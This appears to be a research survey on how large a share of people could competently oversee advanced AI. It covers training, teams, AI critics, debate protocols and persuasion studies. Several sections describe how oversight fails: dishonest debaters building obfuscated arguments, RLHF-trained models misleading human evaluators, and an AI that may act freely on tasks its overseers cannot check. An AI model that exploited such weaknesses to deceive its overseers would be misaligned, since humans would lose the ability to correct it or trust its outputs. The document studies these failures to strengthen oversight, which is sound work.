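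These records are useful for planning recruitment because they show how many applicants a developer may lose to carelessness, boredom and failed tests. To estimate a share of the population, an investigator would also have to correct for who applied. Suppose that 80 per cent of test-takers have degrees, and that 3 per cent of graduates and 1 per cent of other people are competent. Then 2.6 per cent of the test-takers are competent, but in a population where 40 per cent have degrees, the share is 1.8 per cent. Investigators can make this correction for education because surveys record it, but they can't do so for patience or an interest in arguments, which could matter more.

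### From a share to a headcount

The number of overseers a developer needs depends on how long each judgment takes. Christiano estimated that one person working full time for a year could write about 200,000 queries to test an overseer, at 30 seconds each. The same arithmetic applies to answering queries. For *WebGPT*, labellers took about 10 minutes to compare two answers, 20 times as long, so one person could make about 10,000 comparisons a year.

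The OECD's survey covered 31 countries, which have 673 million adults aged 16 to 65, according to Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education and skills. The table is based on the assumption that a developer could hire one in 100 of the competent adults in this group.

| Share who are competent | Competent adults | Overseers hired | 30-second judgments a year | 10-minute judgments a year |
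|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13.5 million | 135,000 | 27 billion | 1.3 billion |
| 0.13% | 870,000 | 8,700 | 1.7 billion | 87 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 6,700 | 67 | 13 million | 670,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 670 | 7 | 1.4 million | 70,000 |

Even the smaller numbers could be enough for some purposes. Christiano and colleagues needed at most 24,000 calls for any type of puzzle, and seven people making 10-minute judgments could handle that many in about four months. The lookup table for low-bandwidth oversight would take 67 people years, but 8,700 people could finish it in under a month.

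Finding the overseers could be harder than finding enough work hours. Suppose one person in 100,000 judges at 90 per cent accuracy and everyone else at 70 per cent. If a developer gave random adults the 20-question test, about 10,700 people would pass by luck for every 100,000 tested. People would have to pass six tests in a row before most of those remaining were competent, and by then more than half of the competent people would have failed one. At 10 minutes a question, finding each competent judge this way would take over 500 person-years of test-taking.

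The developer would do better to recruit from a group in which good judges are more common. If one person in 1,000 in some profession were competent, four tests would be enough, and finding each judge would take about four person-years. But nobody has shown which professions or existing tests would identify such a group.

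## How far training, teams and AI help raise the share

A developer could train ordinary people to oversee AI, have several of them judge each question, or give them an AI assistant, instead of searching for the rare people who are competent without help. Any estimate of the share of competent people has to state what help they get, because someone who fails alone might succeed after a week of practice or as part of a group.

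### Superforecasters

The best evidence that people's judgment can improve comes from forecasting. Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran tournaments in which five university groups competed to predict world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The winning group, the Good Judgment Project, also ran experiments on its volunteers. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years.

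The project's organisers randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. The probability training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average estimates from several sources, and to watch for mistakes such as overconfidence. After the first year, the organisers put the five most accurate people from each of 12 experimental groups into five elite teams and called these 60 people superforecasters.

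The table shows average Brier scores in the second year, grouped by when people made their forecasts. A Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probability someone gave each possible outcome and what happened, so lower is better. Someone who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. Always saying 50 per cent on a yes-or-no question would score 0.5.

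| Forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The organisers defined superforecasters as the top 2 per cent of forecasters, but they could as easily have chosen 1 or 5 per cent. The figure therefore doesn't show that 2 per cent of people have a special ability. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), a blogger's review of a book about the project, points out that 2 per cent of forecasters will always be in the top 2 per cent. The reviewer saw no evidence of a gap between them and everyone else. The figure also describes an unusual group, since every volunteer had a degree and had sat through about two hours of tests before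 starting.

Luck explains only part of the superforecasters' success. According to Slate Star Codex, accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with accuracy in the next, and about 70 per cent of the first year's superforecasters kept their status. The top 2 per cent of a normal distribution averages 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.65, such a group should average about 1.6 the following year. Mellers and colleagues saw no such decline. One likely reason is that each superforecaster now worked with 11 other very good forecasters. Their lead over the regular teams in the table therefore reflects both selection and the benefits of better teammates.

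Some of the superforecasters' lead may also have come from effort. In the online discussion *Are “superforecasters” a real phenomenon?*, a participant who had been a superforecaster from the beginning said the biggest difference was how often people updated their forecasts. According to this participant, the best forecasters followed the news and sometimes changed a forecast after the event had happened but before the question closed, while others let their forecasts go out of date.

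This is encouraging for a developer, because diligence is probably more common than exceptional reasoning ability. But the same participant warned that paying people to update more often might not make them more accurate. Persistence may also help a judge less than a forecaster, because a forecaster who keeps checking the news gets new evidence, while a judge with a finished transcript can only reread it.

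*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that researchers could find, train or assemble "superjudges" much as the forecasting project did with superforecasters. Irving and Askell note that the superforecasters' accuracy could be traced to particular methods, which people could learn and improve with practice. The comparison is weakest on feedback, because judges will face questions whose answers nobody can check. Events eventually settled every forecasting question, so the project could measure who was good and forecasters could see how they were doing. Irving and Askell say they would have little confidence in a judge's skill on uncheckable questions if it failed to carry over even between known subjects.

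### What training does to the share

In each of the four tournament years, trained people working alone scored 6 to 12 per cent better than untrained ones, a gain of roughly 0.3 to 0.6 of the standard deviation among forecasters. If training helped judges as much, it could greatly increase the share who qualify, especially if the bar is high. The table assumes that skill follows a normal distribution and that everyone gains half a standard deviation.

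| Bar, in standard deviations above the untrained average | Share before training | Share after training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 3 times |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.62% | 5 times |
| 4 | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 4,300 | 7 times |

The share grows fastest at the highest bar because a normal distribution thins out quickly there. For every person above a bar set four standard deviations above the mean, about six more are within half a standard deviation below it.

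This result depends mostly on the assumption that everyone gains equally. If the training mainly teaches weak judges what strong judges already do, the average could rise by half a standard deviation without anyone new clearing a high bar. In the tournament's first year, the most able forecasters seemed to benefit less from training, perhaps because they had less room to improve. This pattern did not recur in later years, so it may have been chance. Researchers who train judges should therefore report how many clear the bar with and without training, not only the two averages.

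The benefits of training also have to last. Irving and Askell write that brief probability training still improved forecasts one to two years later. This is weaker evidence for a single session's effect than it sounds, because the organisers revised the training each year and forecasters could reread it. The benefit of one session clearly lasted through a season of about eight months. A developer could repeat such a short session, so it would matter little in practice whether the benefit lasts eight months or two years.

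It is less clear whether the skill would carry over to judging arguments. The training worked across many subjects, from elections to missile tests, but the task was always to estimate the probability of an event. Of the methods taught, looking up how often similar events had happened had the clearest link with accuracy. A judge could use that method to assess a claim that a new bridge will fail, but it wouldn't help her notice a missing step in a proof.

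Argument mapping is closer than forecasting to what a judge does. It involves diagramming which claims support which conclusions, so an unsupported claim should be easier to see. This might have helped the participants in Ought's film-review experiment, who often missed that part of a claim had no evidence behind it. Irving and Askell list argument mapping with practice, peer review and tournaments as training worth testing, but report no measured effect. A developer therefore can't use the forecasting results to estimate how much a course in argument mapping would raise the share of competent judges.

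Just telling people about their biases usually does little to correct those biases. People tend to do better when they learn a procedure, such as listing reasons why their first answer might be wrong, and then get repeated feedback. In the tournament, people who had taken part before were not significantly more accurate than newcomers. The number of forecasts someone made on each question predicted their accuracy better than how long they had been forecasting.

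### Why majorities help

Condorcet's jury theorem, named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician, explains when a group will be more accurate than its members. Suppose that an odd number n of judges vote on a yes-or-no question, that each is right with probability a, and that their errors are independent. The majority is right with probability

Σ C(n, k) aᵏ (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2.

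As the group of judges grows, the probability that the group is right approaches 1 if a is above one half and 0 if a is below one half.

Voting could greatly raise the share. In the earlier illustration, 2 per cent of adults judged debates with 90 per cent accuracy and everyone else with 70 per cent accuracy. A majority vote among nine independent judges from the less accurate group would be right about 90 per cent of the time. Nearly every adult could then contribute to competent oversight, even though only 2 per cent could provide it alone.

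Amplification could benefit even more. If five overseers each get 5 per cent of steps wrong independently, at least three must make an error on the same step for the majority to fail. The probability of this is

10(0.05)³(0.95)² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.12 per cent.

The 40-step tree would then succeed about 95 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for one overseer. This gain applies only to steps with answers that people can vote on. If five overseers split a question in five different ways, there is no majority, and the developer needs another way to choose a split.

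### When people share the same errors

The benefit of voting mostly disappears if the overseers make the same mistakes. Suppose each of the five still gets 5 per cent of steps wrong, including 4 per cent that all five get wrong. Voting corrects almost all the other errors but none of the shared ones. If the shared errors fall at random among the steps, the tree succeeds with probability 0.96⁴⁰, or about 20 per cent, which is only slightly better than one overseer at five times the cost.

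Some questions mislead most people, so judges are likely to share errors. In the study of 106 freelancers by Recchia and colleagues, the probability people put on the right answer depended much more on the question than on the person. Suppose nine judges vote, and each is right 80 per cent of the time on three-quarters of the questions and 40 per cent of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is 70 per cent, but the majority is right only about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent if each judge were 70 per cent accurate on every question. A very large group would do worse, at 75 per cent, because it would get nearly all the hard questions wrong.

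A developer could measure how much judges' errors overlap by giving a group of them the same questions and counting how often several are wrong on the same one. If the overlap is large, recruiting people with different training or backgrounds might help more than recruiting more people. Choosing judges for how well they agree, as some annotation projects do, could increase the overlap.

### Letting the team talk

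In the first year, members of Good Judgment teams of up to 25 people could share news articles, explain their forecasts and criticise one another's reasoning on a website. They were more accurate than people who worked alone but could see the crowd's forecasts, who were in turn more accurate than people who could not see those forecasts. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that teams beat individuals in all four years.

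Teamwork improved each member's own forecasts before anyone combined them, so this benefit is separate from the one in the jury theorem. It also overlapped with the benefit of training. In the second year, trained and untrained teams both averaged 0.16 in the last week of a question, so a developer can't assume that using both training and teamwork will give the full gain from each.

Judges may gain less from discussion than forecasters did, because judges of one debate have all read the same transcript, whereas each forecaster might have read a different news article. Judges could still point out flaws that others had missed, but one who has fallen for a bad argument might also persuade the rest, turning independent errors into shared ones. Having everyone vote before the discussion can limit this. In the similar Delphi technique, which Irving and Askell mention as a way to organise teams,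 people answer separately, see a summary of what the others thought, and then revise their answers.

The way a team combines its answers can also make shared errors worse. The Good Judgment Project averaged forecasts on the log-odds scale, gave more weight to people with better records, and then made the result more extreme by raising the odds to a power. With an illustrative exponent of 2, an average of 70 per cent, or odds of 7 to 3, becomes 49 to 9, or about 84 per cent. This adjustment makes sense when people hold different pieces of evidence, because together they know more than any one of them. But if they are all 70 per cent sure for the same bad reason, it makes the team more confident in the mistake. The project could estimate the best exponent from questions that events had settled. A developer would have to estimate it from questions with known answers and assume that it also suited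 questions without them.

Teams also need more people. Irving and Askell could not rule out that training an advanced AI would take thousands to tens of thousands of people and millions to tens of millions of short interactions, and putting nine judges on every question would multiply that work by nine. The developer could avoid some of the extra work by starting with one judge and using a team only when that judge is unsure, but the judge will get some questions wrong without feeling unsure.

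### Help from an AI critic

An AI assistant could make an overseer's job easier by showing her where to look. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk from his time leading alignment research at OpenAI, Jan Leike gives the example of a large program with subtle bugs that a person may never find alone. If an assistant points out which line is wrong and which input makes it fail, she can check for herself. Leike thinks judging work is easier than producing it in many fields, although he mentions exceptions in cryptography.

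In an early test of this idea, published in 2022, OpenAI asked people to look for flaws in summaries. An AI had written some, and people had written the others, including some with a deliberate flaw. People who saw critiques written by a language model found more flaws in all three kinds. Leike described the effect as still fairly subtle. He also acknowledged that the deliberate flaws may not have been very hard to find, so the test could not show how much critiques help people find mistakes they would otherwise almost always miss.

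These models were much weaker than today's, and a better critic would presumably find more flaws. But an overseer can find more flaws either because she understands the critic's points or because she believes whatever it tells her, and counting the flaws she finds doesn't show which.

Suppose one overseer finds 40 per cent of flaws on her own, and an assistant points out 80 per cent of them. If she recognises 90 per cent of the real flaws it points out and finds 40 per cent of those it misses, she catches 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 80 per cent, of the flaws. A second overseer who understands none of the work and accepts every criticism also catches 80 per cent.

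To tell the two overseers apart, an investigator would have to include cases where the assistant is wrong. Some answers should contain a flaw that the assistant fails to mention. The first overseer still catches 40 per cent of these flaws, while the second catches none. Other answers should be sound but wrongly criticised by the assistant, and the second overseer will always reject these. If a test leaves out these cases, the measured share of competent overseers could approach 100 per cent just because the assistant is good.

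Leike's proposed trial could be adapted to measure how much AI help raises the share. The investigator takes an AI's answer to a real question and makes a second version with a subtle flaw. Each participant sees one version, chosen at random, with or without an assistant, and tries to find the flaw if there is one. Unlike sandwiching, this doesn't require experts who can answer the question, because the investigator knows what was changed. An audience member objected that the change might leave traces in the text, so an assistant could detect the edit without understanding the flaw. Leike agreed that this could be difficult to avoid, and that if an AI made the change, a similar assistant might be especially good at guessing what it was.

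### Whether help replaces skill with trust

Researchers who study human-AI complementarity look for ways to divide work so that people and AI together do better than either alone. Outperforming both is a harder standard than people improving with help. The freelancers who researched an AI's answers online didn't meet it. Bowman and colleagues' participants did, but perhaps mostly by trusting the assistant when they didn't know an answer.

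More recent oversight assistants specialise in problems where something is hard to find but easy to confirm. One kind searches huge numbers of prompts for those that make another AI give harmful advice. The overseer only has to read the AI's reply and decide whether it is harmful, which many people can easily do when the harm is obvious. This lowers the skill required, because she can check what the assistant found without trusting how it searched.

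This doesn't work for everything an assistant might report. If it finds no harmful replies, the overseer can't tell whether the AI is safe or the search was poor. Other assistants describe what makes part of a neural network active. A person can't confirm such a description by reading it, but a program can test whether it predicts the network's activity on new inputs. The overseer then has to trust the program or understand the test well enough to know what it might miss. One way to test whether such an assistant has helped her is to ask her to predict the behaviour of the AI under review and check her answers.

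Leike describes a sequence of tasks in which the overseer depends more and more on AI. She can judge the easiest tasks alone, so developers can train an assistant on those and have her check its work. With its help she can judge harder tasks, such as whether a large program is free of bugs. Developers can use those harder tasks to train a stronger assistant, but she can no longer check that assistant's work unaided. From then on, her judgments are only as reliable as the earlier assistants, and a mistake by one of them could affect everything that depends on it.

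Leike said he didn't know how anyone would reliably tell which tasks an assistant could be trusted with. An AI might recognise more accurately than its trainers which tasks people can check, and do anything on the rest. He agreed with an audience member that developers could get very far using only tasks where the overseer can still check her assistant directly. On those tasks, a developer could use planted flaws and false criticisms to count how many people check the assistant well.

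Leike's longer-term aim is for machines to do all the intellectual work of evaluation, so that people only have to express their preferences. Almost any adult might be able to do that, though he notes that even this is hard in complicated situations. The competence requirements would then apply mainly to the AI assistants, and the developer would need at least a few people who could tell whether the assistants met them.

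## Checking whether competence survives persuasive AI

In most of the tests above, nobody had tuned the arguments to fool the judges. A real overseer would have a harder job, because engineers train the AI on her verdicts. Suppose she rejects a certain kind of bad argument 95 per cent of the time. If the AI tries 50 versions during training and her mistakes are independent, there is a 92 per cent chance that she will accept at least one. Training then rewards any version she accepted, so she sees more of the arguments she gets wrong.

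Tests that use ordinary arguments may therefore greatly overestimate the share of people who are competent. A small loss of skill can cancel all the gains from training. Suppose skill follows a bell curve, and optimised arguments lower everyone's effective skill by half a standard deviation. If competence requires skill two standard deviations above the original average, the share who qualify falls from 2.3 to 0.6 per cent. If it requires four, the share falls from one in 30,000 to about one in 300,000.

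### Errors that neither debater can find

Some arguments could defeat even a judge who never makes a mistake. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano report that the dishonest debater in their physics debates could often build what they call an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. The debaters argue over whether the number has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater says it does. She runs a quick test that can show that a number has factors without finding them, and offers a proof that the test works. The liar says it has none. He picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it.

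The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but if she could reliably tell which, she could work out the factors. So the debate moves to one of the claims, and the liar splits that range in two as well. After 20 rounds, the full argument would cover about a million ranges, of which at most two contain a factor. A judge who checked 1,000 of them at random would have about a 0.2 per cent chance of finding a false claim.

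Meanwhile, the liar can say that the honest debater's proof contains a mistake he can't find. The judge then has two long arguments, each with a critic who says it is wrong but can't say where. Every step she checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step she checks in the liar's.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate. The honest debater could explain that checking her proof is far easier than factoring the number, so it means more when nobody finds an error in the proof. They were more worried about physics, where they could apparently construct obfuscated arguments for every question they were studying. Honest arguments in physics were also long. One had about 30 steps with less than half of it written out. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident about a final step, which Barnes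 and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

Better judges alone would not solve this problem. The team had already accepted only judges who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly. Such screening can exclude careless people, but even a perfectly careful judge would see a series of correct steps and an objection that nobody could pin down. She could check every step, but then the debate would save her no work. An expert might sense that something was wrong, but this helps less once the AI knows the subject better than she does. When a reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically.

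Amplification has a similar weakness. An overseer may split a question into parts that her AI assistants don't know how to answer, and the split can look good unless someone works through the whole tree. If arguments or splits like these were common, almost everyone would fail a test that included them. The developer would then need better rules, and recruiting more people would not help.

### Prover-estimator debate

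*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes debate rules that don't require the honest side to find the error. One AI, the prover, gives an answer and splits its supporting argument into subclaims. The other AI, the estimator, assigns each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim and labels its probability too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. The prover gains points if the label is correct, and more points the further off the estimate was. At the end, a human decides whether one narrow claim is true.

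Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, only one of which is false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover does the same in the next round, the estimate will be off by about 1 point. The prover gains very little because the estimator only had to express the right amount of doubt.

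An honest prover can win if she can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, so a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug. If two-thirds of the studies support it, ρ is 4, however many studies there are. A claim that is true only if 100 subclaims are all true has a ρ of 100.

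The protocol may therefore reject a long mathematical proof even if every step is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the estimator can still beat false arguments on average, stable or not. Instability also increases the number of debates needed for a useful training signal, which grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. Five rounds would require about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4 and 100,000 if ρ is 10.

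The proof treats the human's final answer as correct, so competent people are still needed, but debate could make their job much easier. For example, a debate about a large change to a program might end with the question of which version of a software library is in use, which many programmers could check. The proof guarantees only that honesty earns the highest reward on average during training, not that the human will reach the right verdict in every debate. The result is also purely theoretical so far, and the July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

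### When training makes answers more convincing

There is some direct evidence that people judge an AI's answers worse after it has been trained for approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used small models and automatic substitutes for human ratings. People then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which.

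For the reading task, 35 freelancers had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long text, and could consult the text. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it. Participants earned more for correct verdicts. Wen and colleagues ran two versions of the reading task, one with a model trained on predicted judgments of similar answers and the other with a model trained on general chatbot preferences.

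| Task | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after | People whose error rate rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar answers | 43% to 59% | 41% to 65% | 71% |
| Reading, general preferences | 41% to 48% | 47% to 70% | 76% |
| Programming | 31% to 46% | 30% to 48% | 90% |

The models hardly became more accurate. After one kind of training, readers did worse than chance. Neither the readers nor the programmers seemed to be trying less hard, since readers used the full three minutes both times and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs.

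The training was unusual, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the software had cut the stories so short that more than 85 per cent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The automatic judge didn't receive the story at all. A model trained this way can learn to sound right even though it can't learn to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems for the general-preferences version and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training.

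In a reply on the forum LessWrong, the original team said they had withheld the story from the automatic judge to imitate people who have no time to check long texts. They added that many companies still cut texts short in training. The critics did not repeat the human part of the study, so its results are still evidence of how convincing wrong answers can affect people's judgments, though they are poor evidence of how often ordinary training produces such answers.

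Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators of different ability either. About a quarter of the readers did not get worse, and some of them may have been harder to mislead. But the groups were small, so some may have been lucky.

### Persuasion on opinions and donations

Much larger studies have measured how well AI changes people's minds when there is no right answer. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how much their agreement changed compared with that of people who chatted about something unrelated.

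| Persuader | Number | Average shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | 6 models | about 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the topics, had paid time to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a professional canvasser.

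These results don't show that people judge badly, because someone who hears good reasons for a policy should probably agree with it more. The listeners also heard only one side, had no reason to look for errors, and earned nothing for being right. In a debate, both sides would have a persuasive AI, which might help judges find the truth. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters led judges to more truthful answers when the debate was about a text hidden from the judges.

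Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the factual claims in the conversations and asked listeners whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with this suspicion. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with how far people's views moved. A judge who noticed false claims this rarely would be of little use without an opponent to point them out, though someone told to look for errors might notice more.

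The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. When the researchers limited it to messages of about 55 words, sent at human speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. This is encouraging for debate, because most versions already limit the length of statements. But such a limit only brings the AI down to the level of expert humans, and a judge may still struggle with debaters that persuasive.

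Knowing more about the issue gave listeners little protection. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less and 5.4 points among those who knew more. Among the people the researchers could survey again five to ten months later, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading would not help a developer much, because training would already have used the judge's verdict by then.

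### Keeping one misled overseer from misleading others

In amplification, if one copy of the overseer falls for a misleading argument, she can pass it on to other copies in her reply or in the subquestions she writes. The other copies can outvote an occasional random lapse, but they can't outvote this error, because the same argument will convince every copy that reads it.

To deal with this, Christiano proposes security amplification, which combines copies of an overseer into a group that is harder to mislead than any one copy. The group breaks a long message into pieces, and each copy sees only one. If every piece is too simple to mislead her, the group can safely handle a message that would have misled her if she had read it whole. Groups can then form larger groups that withstand more elaborate messages.

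To make "simple" precise, Christiano defines the complexity of a question Q as

k(Q) = −log μ(Q),

where μ(Q) is the probability that someone would produce Q by making up questions at random without meaning any harm. With logarithms to base 2, a question that would turn up one time in a billion has a complexity of about 30. Part of a question is simpler than the whole if it could have come from many other questions too. For example, "Which places are warm in January?" says little about who is asking or why. If the overseer splits a question into 16 parts, each part is simpler as long as nobody could guess the original from it more than one time in 32. Christiano doesn't think this definition is the right one, and expects a better one to replace it.

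Low-bandwidth oversight applies the same idea more strictly, because people can search its small set of inputs for dangers in advance. Christiano guessed that people looking for misleading questions would find them at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. On that guess, ten people writing 2 million questions in a year could find as many misleading ones as random sampling would find among 20 million to 2 billion.

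He would be surprised if such a search found anything that misled a careful overseer. But he was imagining a thoughtful AI researcher or futurist familiar with all the known problems, and he acknowledged that people differ in how easily a message can mislead them. Restricting inputs would probably increase the number of people who could do the job safely. The size of the increase depends on the simplest message that misleads an ordinary adult, which nobody appears to have measured.

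### Testing people with optimised arguments

An investigator could measure the loss by giving each person two sets of questions with known answers, divided at random so that they are equally hard. One set would come with ordinary arguments, and the other with arguments from AIs trained to win verdicts from a separate group of judges. The investigator would then count how many people meet the standard on each set, since the few who still do well against the trained AIs may be the ones a developer wants to hire.

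Both the honest and the dishonest side need this training. If only the dishonest side had it, a person could pass the test by distrusting anything that sounded polished. The investigator should record how often each person accepts false answers separately from how often they reject true ones, and should use the same limits on time and length as the real scheme.

The test has to be long. With 100 questions in each set, a person who is right 90 per cent of the time will typically score between 87 and 93 on either set. A drop of 10 points between the sets would usually be too large to put down to luck, but a drop of 5 would not.

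When someone reaches a wrong verdict, the investigator also needs to know whether anyone could have done better. Experts with plenty of time could look for the flaw in the same transcript. If they can't find it either, the failure is evidence against the rules of the debate rather than the person.

People who pass should then take another test, with AIs trained on the verdicts of others who passed. Arguments tuned to average judges may fail at first against unusually good ones, but a developer who hires those judges will train its AI on their verdicts, and the AI may find the mistakes they make.

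The results apply only to AIs about as capable as those in the test. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025) reports that overseers succeed less often as the systems they oversee become more capable relative to them. The overseers were language models, so people's success may fall at a different rate. An investigator could measure that rate by repeating the test on people with increasingly capable debaters. If the share who pass is still falling with the strongest available debaters, it will probably be lower for the next generation of AI.

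## Why researchers disagree about whether the share is near zero

Researchers who doubt that many people could oversee an AI well can mean several different things, and each would lead a developer to do something different:

| What "near zero" can mean | What a developer would do |
|---|---|
| Few people could do the job without training | Train people, then test them |
| Few could do it even with training, but enough to staff a project | Search widely and screen carefully |
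| Nobody could do it, because the job is beyond human ability or because no one knows what good oversight looks like | Change the human's role, or do the missing research first |
| The share hardly matters, because a written procedure or an AI does most of the work | Find people who can write the procedure or check the AI |

Nobody in the exchanges below gives a fraction of the population, and the closest figures are headcounts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the best-known pessimists about AI safety, wrote in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018) that clearing even 100 people as trustworthy enough to take part would be "a huge damned ask". Paul Christiano replied that needing a million people wouldn't be a dealbreaker. Yudkowsky was discussing how many people a project could vet, and Christiano how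 many it could use, so neither estimated how many have the skill.

### Whether many ordinary minds add up to an exceptional one

Yudkowsky imagines workers who each exist for one day. They start out knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. Working in sequence, they must invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that depends on calculus. He chose this task because he doubts any everyday metaphor could explain the method well enough for someone to design with it. None of the workers has time to understand the method. He can see them succeeding only by following rules that together run some other intelligent program, which they would understand no better than a trained dog understands the computer it operates.

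Even if the program worked, a group in which nobody understood its design could not steer it, because nobody could tell whether the design served a good or bad purpose. Yudkowsky calls such a group a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who produces Chinese sentences by following rules without knowing the language. The man could not use those rules to order the food he likes.

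Yudkowsky is even more doubtful about less able workers. As he understood it, the scheme would start with agents less capable than an average person, and he wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who each lived for a day would ever invent fire or the wheel. But he thinks a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano "could do nice things". So he thinks some people could do the job, but that the scheme can't give them enough time, because training needs far more examples than anyone could collect if each took a month.

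Christiano agrees that a group of well-meaning people can produce a harmful system. In his view, harm comes from particular kinds of optimisation, such as a search for whatever wins approval. He wants to start with agents that don't optimise in these ways and combine them without introducing such optimisation. He also accepts that amplification can do no better than letting the person think for an arbitrarily long time. He is more optimistic because he expects people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each person has only a short time to think.

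Researchers disagree mainly about whether people can split up difficult thinking. In the comments, Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, could match one scientist working for a year. The group would have nearly 2,000 times as much working time, and a sceptical commenter thought they probably could. But the commenter doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, although they would have over 40,000 times as much working time. If it takes two days to learn what earlier workers found, someone with a week still has time to add to it, but someone with ten minutes can't catch up.

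Christiano doesn't think every worker has to catch up. One person could know part of a theory and another the rest. He argues that people can divide among themselves anything they can state formally, and that intuition mainly lets one person reach the same conclusion faster. In a related online discussion, someone else objected that people notice a connection between two parts of a problem only when one person has both in mind. If that is right, a group could write down every part of a theory and still miss how the parts fit together.

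Companies are a partial counterexample to Yudkowsky's argument. As another commenter on his post pointed out, they make things that no employee fully understands, and they usually stay roughly on course because executives keep an overview. But executives have years to build that overview, so companies are weak evidence about workers who have only a day.

Estimates of the share depend on how much time people get for each task. Someone who fails at a 15-minute task might do it well in a week, so a test of short tasks could put the share near zero even if many people could do the job more slowly. The slower version would give a developer much less training data, with one example from 40 hours of work instead of 160.

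Replying to a comment on the post, Christiano forecast that within one or two years people would convincingly demonstrate how to split tasks of this kind into tiny pieces without just following rules they don't understand. This hadn't happened when someone asked about it two years later. Christiano said progress was much slower than he had hoped, though he was still happy with it on some easier questions. He invited people to check again in another year and to count a lack of improvement as further evidence against him.

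The relay experiments described earlier don't settle the question. A better test would give able, practised people a problem that none of them could learn to solve in their allotted time, and hide a harmful feature in one of the proposed solutions. If the group solved the problem and noticed the harmful feature, Yudkowsky should become more optimistic. If it solved the problem but missed the feature, that would be the failure he fears. If groups repeatedly failed to solve such problems, Christiano should become more pessimistic.

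The researcher Rohin Shah had a weak intuition that many important tasks resist splitting, but he was optimistic that experiments could settle it.

Some of the disagreement came from confusion about what Christiano was proposing. Yudkowsky warned that he might have misunderstood the proposal he was criticising. Christiano later endorsed Alex Zhu's *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* (2018) as a reasonable account of his views, but only after asking Zhu to correct serious errors in earlier drafts.

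### Whether exceptional people would do better

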